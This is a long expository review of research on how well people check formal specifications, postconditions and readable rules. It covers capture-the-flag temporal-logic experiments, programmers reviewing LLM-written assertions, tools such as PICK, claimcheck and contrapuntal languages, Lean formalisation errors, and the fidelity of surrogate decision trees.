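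The tree is not badly designed, since the rule depends on three facts and any tree for it needs at least three questions. Asking about the missed payment before the income would only move the problem, because the path for a low earner with a clean record would then include the clean record, which also makes no difference.

The applicant only has to follow one path to predict the decision, but to find out whether their income mattered, they have to leave that path and see what would have happened to people with other incomes. That takes a few seconds in this tree. In the 31-node diabetes tree that Bastani and colleagues gave their students, a condition near the top could have a dozen questions below it on the branch not taken.

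### Why English leaves the search as it was

An exact English translation of a formula allows the same trajectories as the formula. "Stay away from opponents for the first 20 steps" permits capture at step 25, just as G[0,20] does, and there are still 931 quintillion ways to spend the 30 steps. So it is not surprising that Siu and colleagues found no significant benefit from using English in their capture-the-flag test.

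A looser translation, such as "reach the flag in time while avoiding opponents", can even hide the fault, as the summary about ships and harbours did.

### Stopping at the first good plan

The difficulty of the search may also explain affirmation bias. Participants in the capture-the-flag test did much better on valid specifications than on those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

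Answering "valid" after finding one winning plan would produce the observed pattern. This habit can lead to the right answer on every valid specification in the test, because they all allow a winning plan, but it leads to the wrong answer when a person finds a winning plan in one of the many faulty specifications that also allow one.

This habit is understandable, because finding a winning plan gives people a definite result, but if they look for a losing plan and don't find one, they can't tell whether none exists or they haven't looked long enough. Siu and colleagues also cite research showing that people take longer to process negative information and tend to avoid the extra mental effort.

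The selection task has the same structure. The claim that a specification is valid means "if a plan satisfies the specification, it wins." Thinking of a winning plan and checking that the specification allows it is like turning over the 4, because no result can refute the claim. Only a losing plan that the specification allows can refute it, and checking for one is like turning over the 7. For the flag rule, that means imagining a robot that gets caught and looking for a line of the rule that forbids it, and there is no such line if the robot gets caught at step 25.

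Stopping early can't explain all the errors. A person who always stopped at the first winning plan, but made no other mistakes, would be right about all the valid specifications, which were half of the test, and about those that no plan could satisfy. They would therefore score above 50%, but the actual average was 45%. Misreading the specifications is an obvious candidate for the other errors.

Siu and colleagues looked for the same bias in data from Greenman and colleagues' first study, where people judged whether a single trajectory satisfied a formula. People did better there than in the capture-the-flag test, perhaps partly because they had only two answers to choose from and all had some training in LTL. They were right significantly more often than wrong in every comparison except one, in which 11 students judged trajectories that did not satisfy the formula. Results for such trajectories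 were also less clear-cut in the round with 57 students.

Siu and colleagues see this as a parallel to their own result. But people who judge a single trajectory have no other plans to consider, so stopping early can't be the cause. A more likely cause is misreading "until". Anyone who thinks that "red until blue" doesn't require the blue light to come on will accept some trajectories that break the formula, but will never reject one that satisfies it. Greenman and colleagues attribute 29 of the 64 classified errors in the larger round of this task to that mistake, and 9 of 14 in the smaller round. The misreading could therefore explain much of what looks like a general tendency to say yes.

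Stopping early is still a plausible explanation for the mistakes in the capture-the-flag test, but nobody has tested it directly. An experiment could ask people to write down the plans they think of before they answer. If the explanation is right, those who wrongly accept a specification should mostly have written down a winning plan.

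## Do practice, feedback and examples help people check rules?

When people had to draw trajectories before judging a specification, they took twice as long and were not measurably more accurate. Having a program choose which examples people see has worked better, though mostly on tasks easier than checking everything a specification allows.

### Drawing before judging

Active learning means having students do something with the material instead of only reading or listening. A 2014 review of 225 studies of science, technology, engineering and mathematics courses found that active learning raised scores and lowered failure rates. Hurley, Siu and colleagues tried it with people checking specifications.

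The experiment used the flag game, which the robot wins by reaching its target within 30 steps without getting too close to an opponent. Fifty-five people, most of them volunteers from the general public, each judged ten STL specifications. For each one, they said whether every trajectory that obeyed it would win or some could lose.

One group only read the specification. The other two had to steer the robot around the map to produce evidence for their answer. They had to draw three trajectories in which the robot obeyed the specification and won before answering "valid", but only one in which it obeyed and lost before answering "invalid". For example, they could show that the rule that stops protecting the robot after step 20 was invalid by walking the robot into an opponent at step 25.

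One drawing group got no feedback. In the other, a program checked each trajectory and rejected any that broke the specification. After three failures in a row, people in this group could give up and guess, but the researchers marked the guess as wrong.

| Group | Correct verdicts | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

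All three groups did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.45). No group was significantly more confident when right than when wrong. Hurley and colleagues consider accuracy of 60% to 70% unacceptable for most real uses of automation.

### Why 65% is not progress from 45%

The three groups averaged 65%, compared with 45% in Siu and colleagues' 2023 experiment. Drawing can't explain the difference, because the people who only read scored 62%.

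The score was probably higher in 2024 mainly because people chose between two answers instead of three, which raises the score for guessing from 33% to 50%. To correct roughly for this, we can measure how far each score lies between guessing and a perfect score. People got 18% of the way in 2023 and 30% in 2024. Even these figures aren't comparable, because the tasks differed. In the 2024 game, the robot no longer had to bring a flag home, which made winning simpler, but the specifications were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols instead of 17 to 49. The researchers also left out people who gave up.

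The affirmation bias of the 2023 experiment did not clearly recur. The share of correct judgments did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. The drawing rules may have reduced the bias, since two of the groups had to draw three trajectories to answer "valid" but only one to answer "invalid", so accepting a specification was no longer the easy option.

### Good drawings and wrong verdicts

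In the group without feedback, 34% of the trajectories broke the specification, although people had been told to obey it. Some people missed a time limit by one step, some ignored whole parts of the specification, and some drew a few meaningless steps. In the group with feedback, the program rejected 21% of the trajectories (108 of 506). The group with feedback apparently followed the constraints better, but its verdicts were only one percentage point more accurate.

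When people drew trajectories without feedback, those whose trajectories obeyed the rules were more often right about valid specifications but more often wrong about faulty ones. Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance. People could understand the constraints well enough to draw trajectories that obeyed them and still miss the fault.

The two answers required different drawings, so these results don't show that understanding a rule makes people worse at judging it. Someone who wrongly accepts the faulty flag rule has to draw three winning trajectories, and any route that stays well away from opponents will also obey the rule. Someone who rejects it has to draw a losing trajectory that still obeys the rule, which is harder. If they run the robot into an opponent at step 10, which the rule forbids, their verdict is right but their drawing doesn't support it. Some of the correct verdicts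 on faulty specifications must have come from luck or misreading, so the 66% probably overstates how often people knew what was wrong.

The pattern for valid specifications follows partly from logic. No trajectory that obeys a valid specification can lose, so anyone who rejected such a specification could not have drawn the evidence the task required.

The drawings don't quite test whether people accept faulty specifications because they stop checking once they find a good plan. Everyone who answered "valid" had to draw winning trajectories, whether or not they had also looked for a losing one. Hurley and colleagues suspect that drawing focused people's attention on a small part of what the specification allowed.

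At least one participant did look for ways the robot could lose. This person imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and "was trying to get tagged", and if it couldn't get tagged, checked whether it could run out of time. This is a good way to find faults because it doesn't assume the robot will behave sensibly. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to search like this, and also testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who look for such cases at work.

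### What the experiment could have missed

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. About 43 people remained after the researchers excluded eight who had given up and analysed four others separately because they had been thinking aloud. The published averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval of about −6 to 16 percentage points for the effect of drawing with feedback compared with only reading.

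The test also had only ten questions per person. If everyone had been equally good at the task, luck alone would have spread their scores by about 15 points, which is the spread that Hurley and colleagues found. The test therefore could not reliably separate good checkers from poor ones. It found no effect of experience with formal methods, but this is weak evidence that there is none, especially since only seven people rated their experience above 3 out of 5.

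Excluding people judged to have given up may have hidden some of the benefit of feedback. Hurley and colleagues made this judgment afterwards, based mainly on how little time people spent. They excluded 4 of the 17 people who only read, 3 of the 18 who drew without feedback, and 1 of the 16 who drew with it. If these people would have scored badly, excluding them raised the reading group's average the most.

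Feedback does seem to have made the task less unpleasant. Of the fourteen people who complained of confusion or frustration, eight had drawn without feedback and only one had drawn with it. Everyone had just one session, whereas the strong results for active learning mostly come from courses that last a semester or more.

### A tutor built from common mistakes

*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes the LTL Tutor, a free online program designed to give learners longer practice. Learners either choose the formula that matches an English sentence or decide whether a trajectory satisfies a formula. The wrong options are based on misconceptions that Greenman and colleagues had catalogued in students and researchers.

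For example, the sentence might require that if the engine is on at any step, the headlight is on at that step or a later one. With → for "if … then", the options could include:

```
G(engine → F headlight)     correct
engine → F headlight        applies only to the first step
G(engine → headlight)       requires the headlight at the same step
```

A learner who picks the second formula has probably assumed an "always" that isn't there. The tutor shows them a trajectory on which their formula and the correct one give different results, and later gives them more questions of that kind. After five wrong answers, it also explains the misconception that best fits their mistakes.

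By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. The most common mistake was the assumed "always", which accounted for 29% of the wrong answers. The paper reports no test of learners before and after they used the tutor, so it doesn't show whether the tutor corrects these mistakes. On average, each person answered about nine questions and got two wrong, so most probably never reached the explanation that follows the fifth mistake.

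In their slides *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) model a learner's chance of answering correctly as a function of how many questions the learner has already answered. The model allows for differences between students and between formulas. This kind of analysis can show whether people get better at the tutor's questions, but not whether they get better at validation, because none of the tutor's questions is about whether a formula guarantees what somebody wants.

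### Letting a program choose the examples

Researchers can have a program do some of the searching instead of training people to do it. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes PICK, a tool for choosing between candidate rules, such as those an AI model might write from an English request. PICK finds cases that some candidates accept and others reject, and asks the user whether each case should be allowed. It eliminates a candidate once two of the user's answers conflict with it.

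Suppose the user wants the red light to be on in exactly one state, and the candidates include the correct formula and the faulty one that trained people kept writing. PICK can show a trajectory that only the faulty formula allows, in which the light is on, off, on, and then off forever. A user who knows no logic can see that the light was on twice and reject the trajectory, which counts against the faulty formula.

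The researchers tested PICK online on two other kinds of rule, with 50 people in each group. Some of the rules were patterns that describe valid text, such as times of day. The others were access policies, which say who may do what with a document or a computer. One group read the candidates and chose one, or said that none was right. The other two judged examples, either with or without the candidates in view. Averaged over the problems, they reached the correct result this often:

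| | Rules only | Examples only | Examples and rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text patterns (4 problems) | 40% | 70% | 64% |
| Access policies (3 problems) | 44% | 67% | 65% |

On five of the seven problems, at least one of the groups that saw examples did significantly better than the group that only read the rules. Adding the rules to the examples made no significant difference on any problem. Thirteen of the people who only read the rules said they regularly used text patterns, but none of them got both of the hardest pattern problems right.

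One of those two problems had no correct candidate. Only 26% of people who read the rules noticed this, compared with 66% to 70% of those who judged examples. But PICK may also make people too quick to reject every candidate. In the access-policy study, people who judged examples were two to four times as likely as the others to eliminate all the candidates, even though one was correct. Rejecting a correct policy is still a safer mistake than adopting one that is subtly wrong.

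Fifty people who were not assumed to know LTL used PICK, judging only trajectories, and reached the correct formula 56% of the time. In two earlier studies, trained people wrote correct formulas for the same sentences 43% and 44% of the time. The comparison favours PICK, because the trained people had to write a formula from scratch, while the novices always had the correct one among three to nine candidates. Nearly all of the advantage also came from one sentence, about the red light being on in exactly one state.

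The number of examples can stay small. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTEMIS, a similar tool that looks for trajectories on which the remaining candidates disagree, split about evenly. With 16 candidates, the user needs to judge about four trajectories, whereas an earlier tool could require up to 15. ARTEMIS also splits a requirement into parts and shows trajectories for one part at a time, because a trajectory with many variables can be hard to judge.

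These tools only search for differences between candidates. If every candidate for the flag rule stopped protecting the robot after step 20, they would all allow a capture at step 25, so the tool would find no difference there. The user might still come across a bad case by chance.

### Counterexamples for a single rule

When there is only one rule to check, a program has to find revealing cases some other way. If the goal has an exact definition, a model checker can search for a counterexample, meaning a trajectory that satisfies the specification but fails the goal. People then have to understand the counterexample. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023) reports a test at Bosch where participants rated a model checker's raw output and then an explained version of the counterexample. All 13 agreed that the explanation gave them confidence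 in their understanding of inconsistencies. But they were rating themselves, and in the flag experiments people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

The goal often has no exact definition, as with "don't frighten anyone". Hurley and colleagues suggest that in such cases a program could show people trajectories that only just obey the specification. This is possible because STL can measure the margin by which a trajectory satisfies a formula. If the rule is to stay more than 1 square from opponents and the robot's closest approach is 1.1, the margin is 0.1.

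Near misses like this could show that a limit is too loose but might not show that one is missing. The faulty flag rule ignores the distance to opponents after step 20, so a capture at step 25 does not reduce the margin. A robot could keep five squares away for 20 steps, walk into an opponent, and still pass by a wide margin. Hurley and colleagues did not test the idea on people.

### Choosing between descriptions

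Examples can be hard to judge too. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) consider a user who wants to blur every face in their photos except their own. The user edits one photo as an example, but several programs could produce the same edit. If the user is the only person smiling in that photo, the program might blur everyone who isn't smiling. The usual remedy is to have the user edit another photo by hand, which is slow and error-prone if the photo shows a crowd.

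Barnaby and colleagues' tool, Socrates, asks a multiple-choice question instead. For instance, if a table has several rows for the same user, should the program return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original row? Each option is a postcondition, a statement of what must be true of the program's result. Socrates writes the options so that every remaining program fits exactly one of them. It then favours questions that are simple and have a high value of

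```
1 − (programs that fit the most popular option) / (all remaining programs)
```

If 100 programs split 40, 30 and 30, the value is 0.6, so any answer eliminates at least 60 of them.

Eighteen computer science students tried both methods. They answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but gave the right output for only 64.1% of the examples. The average times were similar. Multiple choice had an advantage of 7 percentage points for tasks with tables and 30 to 35 points for tasks with photos, where students often misidentified or overlooked something in the picture. Much of the benefit therefore came from sparing people a tedious inspection. People are also more likely to guess correctly when they choose from a few options than when they fill in a blank table.

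These students did well reading general statements, while PICK's users did better with single cases than with rules. The results are compatible because both tools find where the candidates differ and ask only about that, so users don't have to work out everything a rule allows. Socrates starts from what the user wants, so the study doesn't show that multiple-choice questions would help someone check a rule that is already written.

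### Showing instead of writing

People can also demonstrate what they want and let a program write the rule. Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025) compared this with writing the rule directly in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*. They showed 35 people eight arrangements of coloured objects in and around a box that all followed the same 12 rules about which objects touched or lay to one side of others. The participants then made eight arrangements of their own using the patterns they had noticed, described the patterns in English, and finally wrote them in a formal language they had just learned.

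A program then inferred rules from each person's eight arrangements. It listed the patterns that held in all eight and kept those that would rarely hold by chance. For example, suppose each arrangement has three red objects, and a randomly placed red object has a one in two chance of being west of every blue one. The chance that all 24 red objects would be placed that way at random is about one in 17 million, so the program would treat the pattern as intended.

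On average, the program recovered 92% of the 12 rules from a person's arrangements, while people's English descriptions included 61% and their formal specifications 28%. For three of the rules, the program found them in 74% to 88% of people's demonstrations, but only 3% of people mentioned them in English. The English was also vague. Some people wrote that objects "clustered" around a corner, but some of them meant touching both walls and others meant only nearby.

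These figures probably overestimate how much people intended but failed to write down. Someone who copies the look of an arrangement can reproduce a pattern without noticing it, and the program counts that pattern as intended.

Cuellar and colleagues therefore also showed people two new computer-made arrangements, one from the inferred rules and one from the person's formal specification, and asked whether each matched their own pattern. People mostly said that the first matched and the second did not. The first was always on the left, which may have slightly influenced the answers. A larger problem is that each person saw only one of the many arrangements the inferred rules might allow.

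## Does an English explanation help people check rules written by AI?

Language models write code faster than people can review it, so some researchers want people to review something shorter. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that models should turn a user's request into formal statements that a person can check, such as postconditions. A postcondition states what must be true of the program's result, often in a single line. The person reads it, and a computer checks the program against it. In a test on hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, postconditions written by language models caught one in eight.

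The plan depends on people noticing when the model has written the wrong postcondition. In a 2026 experiment, programmers noticed only about half of the faulty postconditions. Models usually add an English explanation, but an accurate one made no significant difference in the experiment.

### Two postconditions for one small function

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) used 26 short Python functions from a collection that OpenAI made for testing models. One of them takes two lists and returns the elements they have in common, sorted and without repeats. For example, [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] give [2, 3].

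Here are two postconditions for it, where l1 and l2 are the lists and ret is the result:

```
A:   all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret)
     and ret == sorted(set(ret))

B:   ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

Postcondition A requires the result to be sorted, to have no repeats, and to contain only values that are in both lists. Postcondition B requires the result to match a list made by going through the first list, keeping each value that is also in the second list and occurs exactly once in the result, and then sorting the kept values.

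B is faulty. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is [1]. B keeps both 1s from the first list, so it compares [1] with [1, 1] and reports an error. The part about counting doesn't remove the repeat, though it looks as if it would, because it counts how often 1 occurs in the result, which is only once.

Of the people who saw A, 92% recognised it as correct, while 10% of those who saw B noticed that it was faulty. This was the widest gap for any function in the experiment, though each percentage is probably based on only a dozen or so answers. Trying the examples in the function's description would not have exposed the fault, because neither example has a repeated item in the first list.

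Kaufman and colleagues call a postcondition correct if it never rejects a right result, even if it accepts some wrong ones. Postcondition A accepts an empty list for any inputs, because an empty list contains nothing that could break the rule. Nearly everyone called A correct, which it is by this definition, but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

Every faulty postcondition in this task forbade something it should have allowed, whereas the faulty specification in the capture-the-flag test allowed the robot to lose. Faults that forbid too much are often noticed because correct code fails the check when it runs. They do more harm if a programmer or a model treats the postcondition as correct and changes the code until it passes.

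### Half of the faulty postconditions got through

Eighty-six programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, were each given ten items. Each item consisted of a function, its description and one postcondition, usually with an English comment. The programmers were told to assume that the function's code was right. They had to decide whether the postcondition was correct, rate how completely it described the function's behaviour, and say how confident they were.

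The participants accepted 74% of the correct postconditions and 51% of the faulty ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they leaned towards accepting, and they recognised only 49% of the faulty postconditions as faulty, about what coin tosses would produce.

Review like this gives little protection against faulty postconditions. If a model wrote 100 postconditions and 20 were faulty, reviewers who performed like these would accept about 10 of the faulty ones and 59 of the 80 good ones, rejecting the other 21 good ones. About 15% of the postconditions they accepted would be faulty, compared with 20% before the review.

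The tendency to accept postconditions resembles the affirmation bias in the capture-the-flag test. Confidence again did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, at about 4 out of 5 for both. People who caught a faulty postcondition took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. For correct postconditions, right and wrong answers took about the same time. People who accepted faulty postconditions may have been faster because they stopped checking once the rule looked plausible, but those who caught a fault may also have spent some of the extra time confirming it after they spotted it.

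Kaufman and colleagues registered predictions about comments, and noticed the gap between correct and faulty postconditions only once they had begun the analysis. The finding therefore needs to be replicated, but with a p-value below 0.001 it is unlikely to be chance. They found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or practice in writing such checks made people more accurate.

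The completeness ratings are the closest the experiment came to testing whether people notice that a rule allows too much. For the correct postconditions, the researchers compared these ratings with an earlier measure of how many buggy programs each postcondition would catch, and found a correlation of 0.18. They take this as a sign that developers have an intuitive sense of completeness, but the correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation in rank, so a reviewer's impression that a postcondition covers everything is very weak evidence that it does.

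### What the comments added

The researchers paired each postcondition with four different comments and also showed it with none. These are the versions for postcondition A, slightly shortened:

| Type of comment | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Exact | Everything in the result is in both lists, and the result is a sorted list of unique elements |
| Too strict | The result is a sorted set of elements that appear in both lists exactly once |
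| Incomplete | Everything in the result is in both lists, and the result is sorted |
| Incorrect | The result contains all elements that the two lists have in common |

The incomplete comment leaves out the requirement that elements be unique. The incorrect one leaves out part of the postcondition and adds a requirement that isn't in A, that the result contain *all* the common elements.

Kaufman and colleagues found no significant benefit from comments, even exact ones, though they had predicted that comments would help. People with an incomplete comment did worse than people with an exact one (p = 0.037). They got 54% right, compared with 63% for people with no comment, though this difference could be due to chance. Yet they were more confident than people with no comment, at 4.25 out of 5 against 3.99 (p = 0.005).

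With roughly 140 answers for each type of comment, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of five percentage points. The published odds imply that people with exact comments got about two thirds right, so they may have done slightly better than people with none. They also took longer, about 114 seconds instead of 94. The harm from incomplete comments is uncertain, because a p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence when the experiment compares several types of comment. The evidence for the rise in confidence is stronger.

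As with the flag rule, an exact English translation of postcondition B keeps the fault. It could read, "The result is the sorted list of values from the first list that are also in the second list and occur exactly once in the result." To find the fault, a reader still has to think of a first list that contains a repeated value.

Asking people whether they find a specification helpful would not show whether they can find faults in it. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification language rated AI-written specifications for C programs about as highly as the reference specifications for how well they conveyed what a program does. The paper concludes that the AI-written specifications are useful for human understanding, but the students did not have to find faults in them.

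### Which faults readers could see

To learn how people decide, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging postconditions for five of the functions, each shown with an exact comment. In 31 of the 50 cases, the programmer read the English comment first, formed an expectation, and then read the code to confirm it.

Their most successful method was to compare the description with the postcondition clause by clause, which exposes missing clauses. For example, one function requires, among other things, that all its inputs be whole numbers, but its faulty postcondition left that out. One participant said, "We are missing the requirement that they are all integers". In the main experiment, 75% had caught this fault.

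Comparing clauses works badly when every clause is present but one of them does the wrong thing. Postcondition B includes sorting, membership of both lists, and what looks like a uniqueness check, so a reader can tick off every item in the description. Another function must report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A model wrote a postcondition that checks for such a pair among numbers i and j "if i != j", presumably to avoid comparing a number with itself, but this condition compares the values instead of their positions. If the list is [2, 2], the two numbers are as close as they can be, but the postcondition misses them. In the main experiment, only 18% caught the faulty postcondition for this function.

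Trying a case that breaks the postcondition would expose faults like these. People worked through such a case in 18 of the 29 instances where they judged a postcondition faulty, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected a fault and used the case to confirm it. They seldom looked for a counterexample to a rule that seemed right. When they relied at least partly on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 instances.

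The ten got 39 out of 50 answers right, compared with the roughly 28 expected at the success rates of the main experiment. Having to explain themselves may have made them more careful, or they may have been better programmers than most. Ten people are too few to tell, but it would be easy to test whether asking reviewers to explain their verdicts helps.

The postconditions and comments came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023. Current models make fewer mistakes, but the researchers chose one correct and one faulty postcondition for every function, so the models' error rate did not affect the results. The experiment measured how readers respond to a fault. Better models might leave subtler faults that are harder to find. The length of the material is a bigger limitation, because each function fitted on a screen and each postcondition was a single statement, while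 real programs are much longer.

### Translating the rule back without seeing the request

If people overlook faults because they have just read what the rule is supposed to say, one remedy is to have someone read the rule without that knowledge. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this with two language models. The first is given only the formal statement and translates it into English. The second is given only that translation and the user's request, and decides whether they mean the same thing.

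In one example, the request is for a method that "removes the front element" from an array *a* and returns the result as *c*. The formal statement says:

```
requires a.Length > 0
ensures  a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

The first model describes *c* as containing every element of *a* except the last. The second model compares this with the request and identifies the error: the statement removes an element from the wrong end. A reader with the request in mind could easily mistake the second line for what they expected, since its form is right and only the positions are wrong.

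Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs, each containing a request and a formal statement. The statements were written in Dafny, a language for programs with built-in specifications, or in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, which are mostly used for mathematical proofs. In some pairs, the statement did not match the request. In about a third, the researchers had reworded the statement without changing its meaning, so that a model could not score well just by noticing signs of editing. The scores below average the percentage of matching pairs the method accepted and the percentage of mismatched pairs it rejected, so guessing would score 50.

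| | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model sees request and statement | 84.0 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| The same, with advice on what to look for | 88.9 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| Blind translation, then comparison | 93.1 | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 |

Most of the gain over the second row comes from fewer false alarms. Claimcheck caught slightly more of the mismatches in Dafny (94.5% instead of 92.3%) but fewer in Lean (88.4% instead of 95.9%). The Lean result is worse for someone who mainly worries about faulty rules going unnoticed. But every false alarm takes up a reviewer's time, and users will soon stop paying attention to a tool that raises too many.

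Hiding the request from the first model seems to help. When the researchers let that model see the request, the tool caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer mismatches, presumably because the translation drifted towards the request. The second model also did worse when it could see the formal statement as well as the translation.

A more capable judge may not need the help. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge in the study, a version of the tool scored at most about a point higher than having the model judge once with the same advice. In an earlier comparison that used one model throughout, translating back did worse than judging both texts directly. Many of the mismatches were also easy to spot. In Isabelle and Rocq, most were statements that meant the exact opposite of the request.

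All the readers in this test were language models. The exact comments in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment were also accurate translations of a formal statement, but people saw them next to the code and the postcondition. Neither study had people compare two English texts with the formal statement hidden, so we don't know whether they would catch more faults that way.

### Writing the rule in two languages

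Another way to find errors is to have a model formalise the same request many times and keep the most common version. This fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. In an example from *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a function receives a list of numbers and must return the last position where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. The model Qwen3.6-Flash formalised this request 30 times. Five attempts were correct, but eight wrongly allowed −1 for every list, so keeping the most common version would select a faulty one.

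The faulty postcondition accepts programs with real bugs. For the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the function should return 1, counting positions from 0, because 0 is smaller than the 6 before it. A program that stops its search one position too early returns −1, and the postcondition accepts that result.

Dai and colleagues make the model express the request in two formal languages that a program invents for the task. The program cuts ten of the model's first attempts into fragments, which become the words of the languages, and it cuts them differently for each language. One language might have a single word for "if the list is empty, then …", while the other has separate words for "if … then" and "the list is empty". The program makes sure that swapping words isn't enough to translate any of these attempts from one language into the other. The model then writes ten versions in each language, and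 the method accepts a version only if a solver, a program that decides logical questions, proves it equivalent to one in the other language. The researchers call the languages contrapuntal, after the musical technique of combining independent melodies.

The experiments covered three model settings and two collections of programming tasks. A specification counted as correct if it accepted the right results and rejected the results of every buggy program tested. Depending on the setting and the collection, between 50% and 81% of the specifications that the method accepted were correct, compared with 28% to 70% for majority voting.

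The method achieves this partly by accepting a specification for only 30% of the tasks in the easier collection and 9% in the harder one, compared with 73% and 49% for voting. Most of its refusals were unavoidable, because the model had written no correct version for 61% and 87% of the tasks, respectively. The models were small, and stronger ones would presumably do better. But at these rates, a person would have to write or check the specification for most tasks, and between about a fifth and a half of the accepted specifications would still be wrong.

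Specifications in the two languages sometimes conflict because the request has two reasonable meanings. One task asks whether a word contains another word or any rotation of it ("bca" is a rotation of "abc"). The description doesn't cover the case where the second word is empty. In one language, all ten versions required the answer to be yes, while in the other, eight of ten required no. More checking can't settle this, because only the user knows which answer they want. But the conflict does replace a vague worry about the specification with one specific question, which the user can answer in seconds.

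### When a computer has checked the proof

Mathematicians face the same problem when they use Lean, which checks every step of a proof written as code. If Lean accepts an AI-written proof, the formal statement is proved, but people still have to check that it is the theorem they meant. In March 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) reported a new theorem about charged plasma. AI tools had written the proof and over 10,000 lines of Lean code in ten days, under one mathematician's supervision, and Lean accepted the proof. After the announcement, Sébastien Gouëzel, a mathematician who helps maintain Lean's mathematical library, immediately saw that one symbol in the statement required certain functions to be "analytic", when Ilin had intended the weaker condition "smooth". The proof was valid, but the theorem covered fewer cases than Ilin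 had meant. Ilin and the AI tools had both missed the error. Fixing it was easy and gave a stronger theorem, but Gouëzel had checked only that one line and wondered how many other mistakes there were.

Such slips are common enough that mathematicians have organised the checking. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of more than 7,500 mathematical statements in Lean. Its contributors have corrected 291 that did not say what their source meant. An audit of one set of 100 statements found that at least 14 were unfaithful to their source when the set was released, although only three of those weakened the intended claim. Experts review each new statement, and AI provers then try to prove or disprove it, which often reveals a mistake in the wording. This review can also help people check later proofs. When OpenAI proved in 2026 that the Navier–Stokes equations of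 fluid flow can break down under an outside force, its Lean proof used a statement already in the collection, so readers could rely on a statement that other people had written and reviewed before the proof existed.

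## Does a readable rule describe what the model does?

A rule is guaranteed to describe a model correctly only if the rule is the model. If the model works in some other way, the rule can be wrong, and a person who has only the rule can't tell where.

The bank's loan tree would look the same whether it was the model itself or a surrogate for a neural network. If it is a surrogate, somebody has to check how well its decisions match the network's.

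### Extracting a tree from a model nobody can read

The 31-node diabetes tree that students compared with a rule list came from a method that Bastani and colleagues designed for models nobody can read. It doesn't need to look inside the complex model, only to give it inputs and record the outputs. Applied to a bank's neural network, it would work like this:

1. Learn from past applicants what applicants are like, such as how their incomes are spread, in order to make up realistic new ones.
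2. Start with a tree that has no questions and gives everyone the network's most common answer.
3. Make up 1,000 applicants and run the network on each of them.
4. Find the question that best separates the approvals from the refusals, and add it to the tree.
5. For each new branch, make up another 1,000 applicants who would reach it, and look for the best question there. Keep adding the most useful question until the tree reaches the chosen size.

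To compare questions, the program calculates the impurity of each branch:

```
impurity = (1 − p² − q²) × (share of all applicants who reach the branch)
```

Here p and q are the shares of applicants in the branch that the network approves and refuses. Impurity is zero if the network gives them all the same answer. Suppose the network approves half of the 1,000 applicants, so the impurity starts at 0.5. It approves 100 of the 400 who missed a payment and 400 of the other 600. The two branches have impurities of 0.15 and 0.27, so asking about missed payments lowers the total by about 0.08. The program does this calculation for every possible question, including every possible income threshold, and keeps the one that lowers the total most.

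Making up cases helps because a tree built only from real ones would have very little data for choosing the questions near the bottom. Bastani and colleagues trained the diabetes model on 404 patients, an average of only about 25 for each of the tree's 16 outcomes.

Bastani and colleagues prove that with enough made-up cases, the program will almost certainly produce a tree that gives nearly the same answers as the one it would build with unlimited cases. They don't prove that this tree matches the complex model, and a small tree may not be able to. The questions can also vary from one extraction to the next. When the researchers extracted several trees from the same diabetes model, two trees had the same question in the same place 52% of the time on average with 2,000 made-up cases at each step, and 67% with 20,000. The figures for an older method were 22% and 25%. Two people could therefore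 be given trees that differ in a third or more of their questions as descriptions of the same model.

### What a fidelity of 95% can hide

The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is its fidelity:

```
fidelity = (cases where surrogate and model give the same output) / (all cases tested)
```

Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate matches the model, whether or not the model is right. If the bank's network wrongly refuses a customer, a faithful surrogate refuses them too. Fidelity also varies a lot between tasks. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a program that drives a simulated car up a hill, and the tree chose the same action as the program 81% of the time.

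Suppose a surrogate agrees with the bank's network on 95% of 10,000 applicants. It is then wrong about 500 of them, and they could nearly all belong to one small group:

| Applicants | Number | Surrogate wrong about | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-employed | 600 | 480 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 9,400 | 20 | 99.8% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |

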